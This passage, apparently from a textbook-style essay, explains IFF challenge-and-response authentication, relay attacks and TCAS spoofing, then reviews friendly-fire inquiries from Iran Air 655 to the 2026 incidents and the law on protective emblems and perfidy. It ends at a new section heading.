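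After Anderson published this "MIG-in-the-middle" story, a former officer of South Africa's communications security agency disputed it. He said that the country's IFF did not yet use cryptography, and that crews always switched it off over enemy territory. If it was off, the bomber would not have answered and the trick could not have worked as described. He thought any deception must have been cruder. Others told Anderson that similar tricks had mattered in Korea, Vietnam and the Middle East. The story is weak evidence about the war in Angola because it rests on one officer's account, which another officer contradicts. It still explains soundly how a relay works, and the car thefts show that relays work in practice.

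Reflection is a relay in which the questioner's own side supplies the answer. Suppose an air force fits interrogators to its fighters as well as to its ground defences. When a fighter questions an enemy bomber, the bomber sends the same question to the fighter's wingman, receives the correct answer from the wingman's transponder, and returns it as its own. Including a name in the encrypted reply exposes the trick, because the fighter should receive {B, N}K from a bomber called B, but the wingman's transponder produces {F′, N}K, where F′ is the wingman's name. Each interrogator must also detect its own questions, in case an adversary sends one straight back.

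### What a correct reply proves

The table sets out what a ship can conclude as it learns more about a correct reply.

| What the ship observes | What it can conclude | What it has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| The reply is N encrypted with K | Someone with access to K produced it | Nobody can break the cipher |
| N was random and new | They produced it after the ship asked | Nobody could predict N |
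| The reply arrived after time t | They are within ct/2 of the ship, where c is the speed of light | The ship's clock is accurate |
| The reply contains the name B | Equipment using the name B produced it | Everyone with K uses only their own name |
| The reply matches the contact's distance and direction | The reply came from the contact or from something close to it | The ship can measure both precisely enough |

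The speed of light sets the distance limit. The question has to reach the key holder and the answer has to come back, so the key holder can be no farther away than half the distance light travels between the sending of the question and the arrival of the answer. In Anderson's example, a reply arrives within 20 milliseconds. Light travels just under 6,000 kilometres in that time, so someone with the key is within about 3,000 kilometres. "But that's all you know," he writes. The key holder might be in the approaching aircraft, in another aircraft whose answers somebody is relaying, or even on the ship itself, if the ship's own equipment produced the answer.

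Timing is far more useful when the ship compares it with the radar echo. Suppose an echo shows an aircraft 60 kilometres away. The ship's question and a direct reply travel 120 kilometres in total, which takes 0.4 milliseconds. If the aircraft relays the question to a friendly bomber 150 kilometres farther on and relays the reply back, the signals travel 60 + 150 + 150 + 60 kilometres, which takes at least 1.4 milliseconds. The ship would then see a friend 210 kilometres away and an aircraft 60 kilometres away that has not answered.

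A key holder cannot seem nearer than it is, because it cannot answer a random question before receiving it, though any delay in answering makes it seem farther away. Engineers have applied the same principle to cars. A newer type of radio measures the distance between key and car to within 10 centimetres, so a car can stay locked when its key is on the hall table.

Distance alone cannot show which of two equally distant contacts sent an IFF reply. The wartime manual gives the example of an enemy ship and a friendly ship, both 8,000 yards away in different directions. An operator whose IFF antenna sends and receives in all directions points the radar at the enemy and gets a friendly reply. He then points it at the friendly ship, gets the same reply and reports two friendly ships. The manual advised operators to keep watching until the distances diverged, because the reply would stay with the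 friendly ship's echo. A directional antenna helps, but wartime models had such broad beams that at short range they could pick up replies from all around the ship.

Even with better equipment, measuring direction and time of flight cannot separate contacts that are close together. These measurements would reveal a distant relay like the one in the Angolan story, but might not have distinguished the German bombers that flew among returning British ones.

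A name in the reply is also weaker evidence of identity than it appears if every friend uses the same key. Anyone who holds K can encrypt any name with it, so the name exposes a reflection only because the wingman's equipment gives its own name. A parking garage can instead give each subscriber's token its own key, derived from the token's number, so that a thief who extracts one key can copy only that token. However, the garage reads the token's number first, and an IFF transponder that sent its identity unencrypted to every interrogator would also reveal it to the enemy.

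### Protecting the question and the key

Challenge and response protects the ship from false replies, but an aircraft can still be tricked into answering false questions. The Mark XII system, which many NATO forces used for decades, therefore authenticates the question as well. In its encrypted mode, Mode 4, the interrogator generates a different valid question for each signal, typically 250 times a second, and the transponder replies only to valid questions. If the wartime sets had worked this way, a German radar could not have triggered a reply just by sending a pulse on the right frequency.

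Anderson points out that an enemy can record valid questions and replay them, which makes it risky for crews to leave such equipment on over enemy territory, though in theory they can. A ship can verify that a reply is fresh because it has just generated the random number, but the transponder generates no number and needs another way to tell a new question from an old one.

Bretheim's *Cryptographic Authentication of Navigation Protocols* shows that a receiver with an accurate clock can reject an authenticated radio beacon message if its timestamp is too old. This limits how long a recording stays useful, but it does not stop an adversary from receiving a genuine signal and rebroadcasting it at once. Such rebroadcasting, known as meaconing, needs no key because the adversary neither changes the message nor has to predict it.

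Encryption also leaves the transmission detectable. German stations tracked Allied aircraft by taking bearings on their IFF replies. Under the American manual, operators were to stop interrogating an aircraft once they had identified it, because the signals carried a long way and enemy receivers were constantly searching for them. Authenticating interrogations prevents an enemy from triggering replies at will, but the enemy can still pick up the signals when friendly forces interrogate one another.

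Changing the key regularly limits how long a stolen one works. Each change also causes more friendly aircraft to be mistaken for enemies, because an aircraft with yesterday's key cannot answer today's challenge. Nor does changing keys protect against someone who keeps selling the new ones. In *Electronic and Information Warfare*, another chapter of his textbook, Anderson writes that successful attacks on military communications have rarely relied on breaking ciphers alone, and that most have targeted the supply or custody of equipment and keys. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union largely cancelled out America's technological lead by recruiting people who sold it key material, among them the Walker family.

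Operators sometimes have another clue, because two transmitters seldom sound exactly alike. During the Second World War the Allies had German speakers pose as controllers and give confusing instructions to German night fighters, and each side kept inventing ways to check the voices and defeat the checks. In 1972 North Vietnamese controllers tried a similar trick on Teaball, pretending to be pilots of MiGs that did not exist. The American operators easily spotted these "ghost MiGs" from differences in the signal. Those differences were non-cooperative evidence, and they gave the controllers away because the controllers had imitated what a pilot would say but not his radio's signal.

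### From Mode 4 to Mode 5

Mode 5 uses a newer signal design and encrypts both questions and replies. *Mark XIIA IFF*, written for fiscal year 2013 by the Pentagon's office for operational testing (DOT&E), describes the mode. Mode 5 adds a random delay to each reply, which keeps replies from closely spaced aircraft from overlapping. An interrogator needs the length of that delay so it can subtract it when measuring distance from the reply.

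Before firing, a ship or aircraft can send a "lethal interrogation", a final question that a Mode 5 transponder answers even on standby. A crew can therefore keep quiet near the enemy and still have a last chance to avoid friendly fire. This also makes authenticating the question more important, because an enemy who could forge it could make silent aircraft reveal themselves.

The American armed services developed their Mode 5 equipment separately, and in 2006 the testing office began overseeing the work because it feared the versions would not work together. In June 2013 the Navy led a two-week test off the US East Coast, in which American and allied aircraft used interrogators and transponders from several manufacturers. They flew 272 of 294 planned sorties, and the preliminary results showed no new faults in Mode 5. The Pentagon expected to declare an initial capability in fiscal 2014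 and a full one in fiscal 2020.

These results are good evidence that equipment from different makers could recognize friends under realistic conditions. They provide little evidence of how well Mode 5 would resist a capable forger, and a public report is unlikely to include that information. Everyday faults also remain a danger, as in the Gettysburg incident of 2024.

### Civil aircraft and the ghost over Washington

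Civil aviation developed differently after 1952. An airliner's replies to controllers and the position reports broadcast by newer equipment carry no authentication. Anyone with suitable equipment can read them or send false ones.

Military-style secrecy would work poorly in civil aviation. An airliner needs strangers to know where it is so that they can avoid it, and a key shared by every airline and private pilot in the world would soon leak. Digital signatures would let anyone check a message without being able to forge one. Bretheim explains that they would also require a trustworthy way to link keys to their owners and cancel compromised keys, and that they would not by themselves stop an adversary from rebroadcasting genuine signals.

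The consequences are most serious for the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), the last safeguard against mid-air collisions. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and, if one comes too close, orders the pilot to climb or descend. Pilots must obey immediately, even if air traffic control has told them otherwise. Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues point out in *On a Collision Course* that TCAS was designed without security in mind. After researchers triggered false alerts in a laboratory, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency acknowledged the weakness but judged an attack unlikely in real conditions.

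Over three hours on 1 March 2025, crews approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport received alerts about an aircraft that nobody could see. *Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the events from public flight data and radio recordings. Eight crews reported orders to manoeuvre, two received only warnings, and three aircraft broke off their landings. The system repeatedly showed an intruder at the same altitude, above the affected aircraft and typically less than 400 metres away. Controllers saw nothing there on radar, and visibility was good enough that some crews were landing by sight.

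The researchers ruled out faulty equipment because aircraft from two manufacturers, built between 2004 and 2021, had all behaved the same way. They drew a circle around each aircraft at the distance its TCAS had reported. The circles did not meet at one point, as they would have if the intruder had been stationary and the distances true. A moving aircraft so close by should have been visible. The researchers concluded that a transmitter on the ground had most likely produced a ghost aircraft at false distances. Fresh, encrypted challenges from a military interrogator at least establish that a key holder is no farther away than its reply indicates. TCAS cannot establish this because a civil reply needs no key.

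*Unknown Target* presents this as compelling evidence suggesting that a cyberattack on TCAS has already taken place in flight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), however, analyzed the radio spectrum and traced the false alerts to counter-drone equipment that the Secret Service had activated at a nearby military site. Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson, two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), described the FAA's briefing on this finding in an April 2025 letter to the responsible cabinet secretaries. According to the FAA, the Secret Service had used the equipment outside the agreed limits and without giving notice. The aviation magazine FLYING reported that Senator Ted Cruz blamed improper testing by the Navy and the Secret Service, and that the Secret Service denied testing any drone system in the area that day.

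Longo, Ratto and their colleagues knew of the FAA's finding and thought it compatible with their own. Both accounts point to a transmitter on the ground. The congressional letter mentions filters meant to prevent interference with neighbouring frequencies, which suggests that a signal spilled over by accident, but stray interference does not obviously explain an intruder that kept reporting the same altitude for three hours. The researchers suggest that a counter-drone system could, in principle, create false traffic to keep aircraft out of a protected area.

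The FAA's measurements are more direct evidence of where the signals came from, while the reconstruction gives a better picture of what they looked like to the aircraft. Neither identifies a hostile sender, so the evidence doesn't justify the word "attack". Whether or not there was an attack, the agency's assurance that such events were unlikely outside a laboratory looks weaker, because false alerts had reached airliners approaching to land.

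TCAS treats anything with a plausible reply as an aircraft that the pilot must not hit. The ghost over Washington was an unusual false friend, because it gained nothing from this protection and endangered the real aircraft that made way for it. The crews were still right to obey the alerts, because they had no time to find out who was transmitting and one of the alerts might have been about a real aircraft.

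## Friends and civilians shot at by mistake

The ghost over Washington was mistaken for a friend, and three airliners had to abandon their landings because of it. Mistaking friends or civilians for enemies has done far more harm. In 1988, the crew of an American warship mistook an airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people.

Official inquiries into such mistakes have found faults in the marker, in how a crew read it, in how replies were matched to contacts, and in the rule for contacts that send no reply. Most cases involve more than one of these faults. The armed force that fired usually runs the inquiry, so disagreements between reviewers about the same facts deserve attention.

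### A military reply and an airliner

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the southern Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Airliners and the Iranian air force shared the airfield, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. Captain Will Rogers gave the order to fire seven minutes after his ship first detected the airliner, and two missiles killed everyone on board. He had known about the aircraft for about four minutes and had less than a minute to decide.

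The airliner's transponder was working. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the ship's main radar system recorded only replies in Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use. But in the first minutes of the flight, an operator at a separate IFF console saw a reply in Mode II, which is military, with a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. He announced that the contact was an F-14, though the console never showed that reply again.

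The most likely explanation is a failure of binding, in which another aircraft's reply was attributed to the airliner. The operator had set the console to listen for replies from the area around the airfield. The listening area did not follow the airliner automatically, so he had to move it by hand. Atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that day, and the console may have picked up a reply from a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, who reviewed the inquiry, found this plausible but wrote that nobody could verify where the signal came from. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-020-1* later presented it as fact. Crist's caution fits the evidence better, although no other explanation accounts for the stray reply as well.

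A check of the published flight schedule failed for more ordinary reasons. The officer coordinating the ship's air defence had a sailor look through it, and the sailor found no matching flight. The Navy's historians put this down partly to the dark room, the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's 27-minute delay in leaving.

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote a second review and argued that the stray reply had hardly mattered, because the contact was first labeled "unidentified assumed hostile" and would have kept that label even if nobody had mentioned an F-14. He also did not think the airliner's true reply could have cleared it, because an attacker could send Mode III as a disguise or send nothing at all, as Iranian F-4s had done when they threatened American ships that April. He thought the same of the airliner's route. It was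 inside a recognized air corridor, but such corridors covered more than half the Gulf, and an attacker might well choose to fly in one.

Crowe was right that a reply proves little if anyone can send it. As a result, the ordinary signs of a civil flight gave the people on Flight 655 almost no protection. No enemy forged a civil reply that morning, but the genuine one counted for little because an enemy could have sent the same one. The airliner's remaining chance was to answer the ship's radio warnings. The airliner did not answer, and Crowe blamed its crew for failing to monitor the distress frequency.

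He was less convincing about the stray military reply. Rogers's air-defence adviser had urged him to fire when the contact was 20 miles away, but Rogers was evidently still weighing evidence, because he held off when the ship had detected no matching fighter radar. By the time he fired, his officers had told him that the IFF reply was military and that the aircraft was descending towards him and gaining speed.

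The aircraft was in fact climbing. Crist concluded that the sailor who kept reporting a descent could not have been reading his own display, which would have shown the altitude steadily rising. One of the medical officers consulted by the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which someone convinced of a story rejects information that doesn't fit it. If that is right, the stray reply led the crew first to misidentify the aircraft and then to misjudge what it was doing.

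The two reviewers also disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. Crist thought the last one might have been pivotal, and he censured the air-defence adviser, who had passed it on without checking the display in front of him. Crowe doubted that this one report had been decisive, and on his advice the Secretary of Defense withdrew the censure. Crist's account is more persuasive because it explains why the crew's testimony differed from the ship's recordings. Crowe had also made earlier statements that proved wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that he first described a plane diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal corridor, whereas the inquiry found that it was slower, climbing and inside the corridor. The newspaper's *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that no one in the Navy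 faced discipline.

Another American ship, the frigate USS Sides, also picked up the Mode III reply, and its crew correctly judged the aircraft non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. The aircraft was not heading for the Sides, which made it easier for the crew to give it the benefit of the doubt.

### Two helicopters in an empty sky

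A shortage of time explains much of what went wrong on the Vincennes, but not why two American F-15s shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq on 14 April 1994. All 26 people aboard the helicopters died, including British, French and Turkish officers and Kurdish representatives. Officials of the operation later said that the helicopters had posed no threat and that the pilots had no need to hurry.

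The F-15s were sent to search the no-fly zone before other coalition aircraft entered it, so their pilots expected no friendly aircraft there. The Black Hawks had already gone in, and the crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft that directed the day's flights, knew this. The F-15 pilots twice reported unknown contacts to the AWACS, but nobody told them about the helicopters. The Black Hawk crews could not hear the conversation because they were on another frequency.

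The pilots said they had tried to identify the helicopters electronically and failed. The president of the Air Force's accident board blamed the Black Hawks for using the wrong code. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) rejected this explanation because, with the settings the pilots described, some of their interrogations should have produced a reply whichever code the helicopters were using. The New World Encyclopedia's *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident* adds that the helicopters had the wrong code in one mode but the right one in another, and that the AWACS controllers had not told them about the mistake. A later Air Force analysis could not determine why the F-15s received no reply, so three years of inquiries did not establish whether the fault lay in the helicopters' equipment, the fighters' equipment or how the pilots used it.

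The pilots then went to look, as the rules required. The Black Hawks carried identifying markings, but each F-15 made a single pass, and at that speed, height and distance its pilot was unlikely to see them. The lead pilot identified the helicopters as Hinds, a type that Iraq flew. Black Hawks with fuel tanks on their sides look something like Hinds with weapons on their wings, and the pilots said they had not recognized the difference. When the lead pilot asked his wingman to confirm, the wingman did not say that he had been unable to identify the helicopters, and each pilot fired one missile.

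Another safeguard was a standing order that required pilots to report unidentified aircraft to a commander aboard the AWACS, who had the authority to stop an attack. The pilots had not done so. About a week earlier, other F-15 pilots had at first ignored that commander's instruction to break off from an Iraqi aircraft. The accident board left the reporting requirement out of its report because it believed the commander already knew about the interception. The board also quoted a general who wrongly said the commander had no power to intervene.

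Within 24 hours of the shootdown, commanders added helicopter flight times to pilots' daily orders. This left the transponders unchanged but affected what a pilot would assume about a contact that did not reply. If the F-15 pilots had known that two friendly helicopters were somewhere ahead of them, they would have had reason to ask questions when two slow contacts did not reply.

### When software calls an aircraft a missile

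People classified the contacts in 1988 and 1994, but in the 2003 invasion of Iraq software classified them first. The history of friendly fire in *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) includes a British aircraft and a US Navy fighter that American air defences shot down in separate incidents that spring. Both incidents involved the Patriot, a ground-based system that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its computer compares a contact's speed, height and path with stored profiles and shows the operators what kind of object it appears to be. In this form of non-cooperative identification, the flight path is the proxy.

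On 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew, who had about a minute to decide, interrogated the contact, received no reply and fired in what they thought was self-defence, killing both airmen. The British board of inquiry thought the Tornado's IFF had probably failed. It also found that the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were much too broad, and that the crew had trained to recognize generic threats but not false alarms.

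The computer had identified the target as a missile. Missiles have no transponders, so the crew should have expected no reply if the computer was right. Only a reply could have exposed the error, yet the silence looked like independent confirmation of the computer's identification.

Ten days later, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's record in the war. It criticized the system's largely automatic operation, in which crews learned to trust the software, and judged that military IFF had performed very poorly.

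There is good reason to automate in this way, because a ballistic missile leaves little time for discussion. But ballistic missiles were rare compared with friendly flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a ballistic missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of the "missiles" on the operators' screens would have been friendly aircraft. Even software that was right about 99.99 per cent of friendly flights would therefore have needed someone to check its alarms.

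### The Gettysburg's other sources

The crew of the Gettysburg also mistook aircraft, in this case returning Super Hornets, for anti-ship cruise missiles, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). The cruiser's IFF was faulty, though the crew believed it was working, and Link 16, the data network, had also been down for about three hours that evening. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while its own helicopter landed, and the radar on the carrier's early-warning aircraft was having problems too. TWZ reported that the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes.

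The Navy's investigators nevertheless concluded that the crew could have known the aircraft was friendly. They found that people across the carrier group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting. The group's legal officer saw blue symbols, which mark friendly aircraft, on a contact that others had labelled a cruise missile. The investigators also thought the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the cruiser from firing at the second jet. The Gettysburg tracked a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

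A Navy official told TWZ that the IFF fault was "not just a cruiser issue" and affected ships "across the board". The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting defects in Aegis, the combat system these ships share. The money was probably well spent, since a display that shows stale replies is dangerous on any ship. But a fault common to much of the fleet cannot by itself explain why the Gettysburg's crew fired that night. The Gettysburg differed from the other ships in its long separation from the group, its crew's poor training and the failure of anyone aboard to challenge a captain who had lost track of the situation.

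### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz

CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) was the first official American account of an ally shooting down US fighters in the first days of the 2026 war with Iran. It said that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three F-15E Strike Eagles late on 1 March, US Eastern time, during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. The statement called the incident "apparent" friendly fire and said the cause was under investigation.

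The next day, the Wall Street Journal reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three aircraft with three missiles, citing three people familiar with the initial reports. Many people had pictured a ground battery. Rogoway (2026), the editor of TWZ, could not confirm the report independently but thought it fitted the physical evidence. One F-15E had come down with its tail fins missing and its engines on fire, and everyone had survived. He thought this suggested small missiles fired from behind, because a large ground-launched missile would usually do more damage. The report does not strictly conflict with the earlier account, since a fighter on patrol is part of a country's air defences.

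Neither account explains why anyone fired. Jennings (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, noted that neither government had identified the Kuwaiti unit responsible. Kuwait's military said only that "joint technical measures were taken", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* (2026). That phrase could refer to new IFF keys, a change in radio procedures or something else. If a fighter pilot did fire from behind, investigators will have to ask what he could see, what his controllers had told him and whether the F-15Es' transponders were working. Nine months later, Abraham still described the incident as an apparent case of friendly fire.

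Even less is known about the F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, quotes CENTCOM's preliminary assessment that the pilot ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Iranian forces had just launched several drones and missiles at ships and American forces nearby. The pilot survived. An American official told the Associated Press that US forces had fired on the jet, but it was unclear whether they hit it before the pilot ejected. The full investigation was still under way. CENTCOM's wording is compatible with a silent transponder, a misread display, a reply credited to the wrong aircraft or a pilot who never checked.

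### Tower 22 and the drone nobody assessed

Preliminary accounts deserve caution because they can describe the wrong kind of error. On 28 January 2024 a drone hit the living quarters at Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70. The next day Baldor and Madhani (2024), in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*, cited two unnamed US officials who said that nobody had tried to shoot the drone down, possibly because the defenders confused it with an American drone returning to the base at the same time. This account resembled the radar error at Pearl Harbor, where the enemy also arrived when the defenders expected friendly aircraft.

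Officials soon gave a second explanation. According to UAS Vision, they now believed the drone had flown too low for the defenders to detect it. They also disclosed that Tower 22 had no weapons that could destroy a drone, only electronic systems meant to disable one or push it off course.

The Army's investigation supported neither version. The Washington Post (2025) obtained the report, but the Army withheld more than half of its more than 4,500 pages. At 5:31 a.m., the base's radar showed an unknown object approaching from the south. The watch team and its best camera were following the American drone as it came in to land. Soldiers on the team told investigators they had not seen the attacking drone on their screens, only two objects they took for birds or judged too far away to matter. Nobody ordered the base to take cover, and the attacking drone struck about four minutes after the unknown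 object appeared on radar.

The investigators blamed a "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft". On this account, the crew never identified the drone before it exploded, so they did not mistake it for an American one. A better transponder on the returning drone would have made no difference, because nobody doubted which drone that was. The investigators pointed to exhaustion, poor drills, radars that could not tell whether an object was a drone, and an enlisted night-shift leader whose team did not feel entitled to make important decisions. More senior commanders had also refused the base a system that could shoot drones down.

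The crew of the Vincennes assumed that an unidentified aircraft was hostile, and killed civilians. The night shift at Tower 22 in Jordan made the opposite mistake. They treated an unidentified object as unimportant, and three of their own side died. They could have ordered the base to take cover without deciding whether to shoot, and if the object had turned out to be a bird, people would have lost only a few minutes' sleep.

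### How much better markers would have helped

| Case | Deaths | Marker | Crew or system took it for | Main failures | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | 290 | Correct civil reply, plus a stray military one | F-14 fighter | Link to the contact, reading of altitude, rule for unknowns | Final |
| Black Hawks, 1994 | 26 | F-15 pilots reported no usable reply | Iraqi helicopters | Coordination, visual identification | Final, but lack of reply unexplained |
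| Tornado and F/A-18, 2003 | 3 | Tornado's IFF probably faulty | Missiles | Software classification, trust in it | Final |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | 0 | Cruiser's own IFF faulty | Cruise missiles | Reading of IFF, teamwork | Final, partly redacted |
| Three F-15Es, Kuwait, 2026 | 0 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Preliminary |
| F-16, Hormuz, 2026 | 0 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | "Incorrect targeting" | Preliminary |
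| Tower 22, 2024 | 3 | Nobody interrogated the drone | Nothing, as nobody assessed it | Attention, authority to act | Final, heavily redacted |

Better markers could plausibly have prevented these three shootdowns. If every friendly transponder had worked and every reply had appeared against the right contact, the F-15 pilots over Iraq would probably have held their fire, because they interrogated the helicopters before attacking. The Tornado would probably have survived too, and the Gettysburg's crew would have been unlikely to mistake an aircraft with a steady friendly reply for a cruise missile. In the first and third cases, though, a timely warning from someone who already knew the aircraft were friendly would have worked just as well.

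The case for better markers is much weaker for the deaths as a whole. The shootdowns in the table killed 319 people, and 290 of them were on Flight 655, an airliner that carried no military marker and could not have been given one. More reliable military IFF would have removed the airliner's false F-14 label but would have left it "unidentified assumed hostile". Crowe thought it unlikely that the crew would then have acted differently, though Rogers would have had one fewer reason to fire. The airliner lacked a civil reply that a fighter could not send. Better markers would not have helped the three soldiers at Tower 22 unless someone had first noticed the drone.

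Better markers can also lead a careful crew to fire when it would otherwise have held back. In the earlier example, a ship meets 90 friends and 10 enemies, none of whom forge replies, and its crew counts hitting a friend as nine times as bad as missing an enemy. When 95 per cent of friends reply, nearly a third of the silent contacts are friends, so the crew holds its fire and hits no friends. If engineers raise the reply rate to 99 per cent, only 0.9 friends on average are silent, alongside 10 enemies. The probability that a silent contact is a friend is now about 8 per cent, which is below the crew's threshold of 10 per cent, so the crew should fire.

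The total harm falls from 10 units to 8.1, so the better marker is still worth having. But the ship now hits nearly one friend in every hundred contacts, up from none. People whose transponders fail are worse off than when failures were common, because the crew no longer has a reason to doubt that a silent contact is an enemy.

### No forged replies

None of these eight cases, counting the Tornado and the F/A-18 separately, is known to have involved a forged marker. No completed inquiry attributed the deaths or losses to one, and nothing officials have released about the two unfinished investigations from 2026 suggests forgery.

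This is weaker evidence about how common forgery is than it seems, because seven of the eight are attacks on friends or civilians, and a forged reply is meant to stop an attack on an enemy. When a forgery works, the defenders let the contact pass, and there is no wrecked friendly aircraft to investigate. Anyone looking for forgery would have to study the attacks that got through. Tower 22 is the only one of those here, and its attackers apparently had no need to forge anything. The Army's investigators thought the militants might have expected the base to be watching its own drone land and timed their attack to match. If so, they took advantage of a real friendly drone without copying its marker.

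## Protective signs that anyone can paint

An enemy can forge a red cross with red and white paint, but to forge a modern IFF reply he needs a stolen key or access to someone else's transponder. The red cross is simple partly because armies had to be able to reproduce it quickly with whatever they had, according to D'Cunha and Vignati, two advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). For example, medics who set up a hospital in a barn can mark it with a bedsheet.

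The red cross reverses the colours of the Swiss flag, as a compliment to Switzerland. The red crescent and the red crystal, a diamond-shaped frame, have the same legal meaning. Lawyers call all three "distinctive emblems".

A secret key would suit these signs badly in any case. An air force wants only its own side to read its IFF replies, so it gives the key only to its own side. A hospital needs the enemy to recognize it, and an enemy who held a shared key for checking the sign could also use it to make false ones. (Digital signatures avoid this problem, which is one reason for the interest in digital emblems.)

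No central body issues the emblem. The authority responsible for each hospital or medical unit decides when and where to display it, and may choose not to if the sign would give away a position. The law protects the hospital or unit either way, because the emblem only signals protection that already exists. A missing red cross therefore doesn't prove that a site is unprotected, just as a missing IFF reply doesn't prove that an aircraft is hostile.

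### What supports trust in the sign

Trust in a sign that anyone can copy depends largely on penalties that deter misuse, since the sign itself does not prove who is using it. Suppose misusing the emblem gains an army B and brings a penalty F with probability q. The army has a reason to misuse the emblem unless q × F is greater than B. If one misuse in ten leads to a penalty, the penalty must be more than ten times the gain to deter the army.

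The Geneva Conventions oblige states to prevent and punish misuse of protective signs. But the state best placed to punish an offender is usually the one he was working for, and it may have gained from what he did.

Self-interest discourages some misuse of protective signs. An army that sends fighters out in ambulances gives the enemy a reason to shoot at ambulances, including the ones carrying its own wounded. This deterrent is strongest when both sides have many wounded to move and expect the war to go on. It is weaker for a force with few medics, or for the planners of a single operation who won't need an ambulance themselves. Organizations that work on both sides of a front have the strongest interest in preventing misuse, because they rely on their reputation for neutrality to get through checkpoints, but they can't punish anyone.

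### Ruses, improper use and perfidy

The main rules are in Protocol I, the first *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), which mainly covers wars between states. The United States never ratified it but accepts that customary law also forbids killing or wounding by perfidy.

Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. It defines perfidy as inviting an enemy to believe that the law protects him, or obliges him to protect someone else, with the intention of betraying that belief. Its examples include pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian.

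The same article allows ruses of war such as camouflage, decoys and false information. A gunner fooled by a dummy tank wastes a shell, but a soldier who holds his fire for a man waving a white flag, and is then shot by him, is harmed because he obeyed the law. His comrades may then fire on the next person who waves a white flag, even if that person is sincere.

Forged transponder replies can fall on either side of this line. A false military reply would normally be a ruse, because it invites the enemy to believe that the aircraft is on his side, and it is his orders, not the law of war, that forbid him to attack his own side's aircraft. A pilot who sent a false civil reply in order to get close and attack would be feigning a status that the law does protect. Admiral Crowe feared this trick when he discounted the Iranian airliner's genuine civil reply.

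Article 38 is broader. It forbids any improper use of the distinctive emblems, even if nobody gets hurt, and any deliberate misuse of other protective signs such as the flag of truce.

| Act | Under Protocol I |
|---|---|
| An army sets out dummy tanks to draw fire | Lawful ruse |
| Soldiers attack in the enemy's uniform | Separate offence under Article 39 |
| Soldiers move ammunition in a marked ambulance | Improper use of the emblem |
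| A soldier feigns wounds, then shoots the enemy who comes to help | Perfidy |
| Soldiers get close under a red cross, then kill | Perfidy and a grave breach, the gravest class of war crime |

Soldiers show a white flag to request a truce or talks. They often use it to surrender, but it does not always mean that. The flag covers only the people who show it, so one man waving a cloth from a trench does not commit the others there to stop fighting. The Hague Regulations of 1907 protect an envoy who comes under the flag. An envoy who clearly abuses this protection for treachery loses it, but other envoys remain protected.

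### Doubt and warnings

Article 50 of Protocol I requires soldiers to treat a person as a civilian if they doubt whether the person is one. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for places such as houses, schools and churches. The crew of the Vincennes did the opposite when they labeled Flight 655 "unidentified assumed hostile".

The presumption has no set threshold of doubt. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that it would apply the rule only where substantial doubt remained, and that the rule would not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. That reading gives a frightened crew considerable latitude to shoot. Even so, the rule requires the side that wants to shoot to produce the evidence.

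Under Article 13, a civilian medical unit such as a hospital loses its protection only if someone uses it, outside its humanitarian work, to harm the enemy. Even then, the enemy must first give a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and may attack only if the warning goes unheeded. Guards with light weapons, wounded fighters in the beds, and rifles that staff have taken from those fighters don't count as harmful use.

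A warning is a little like an IFF challenge because it calls for a response. Staff who receive one can deny the accusation, invite an inspection, expel the gunmen or move the patients. But a warning also gives the gunmen time to leave. The phrase "where appropriate" limits this drawback, since soldiers under fire from an ambulance need not wait an hour for the shooting to stop.

### Does one forgery count against the rest?

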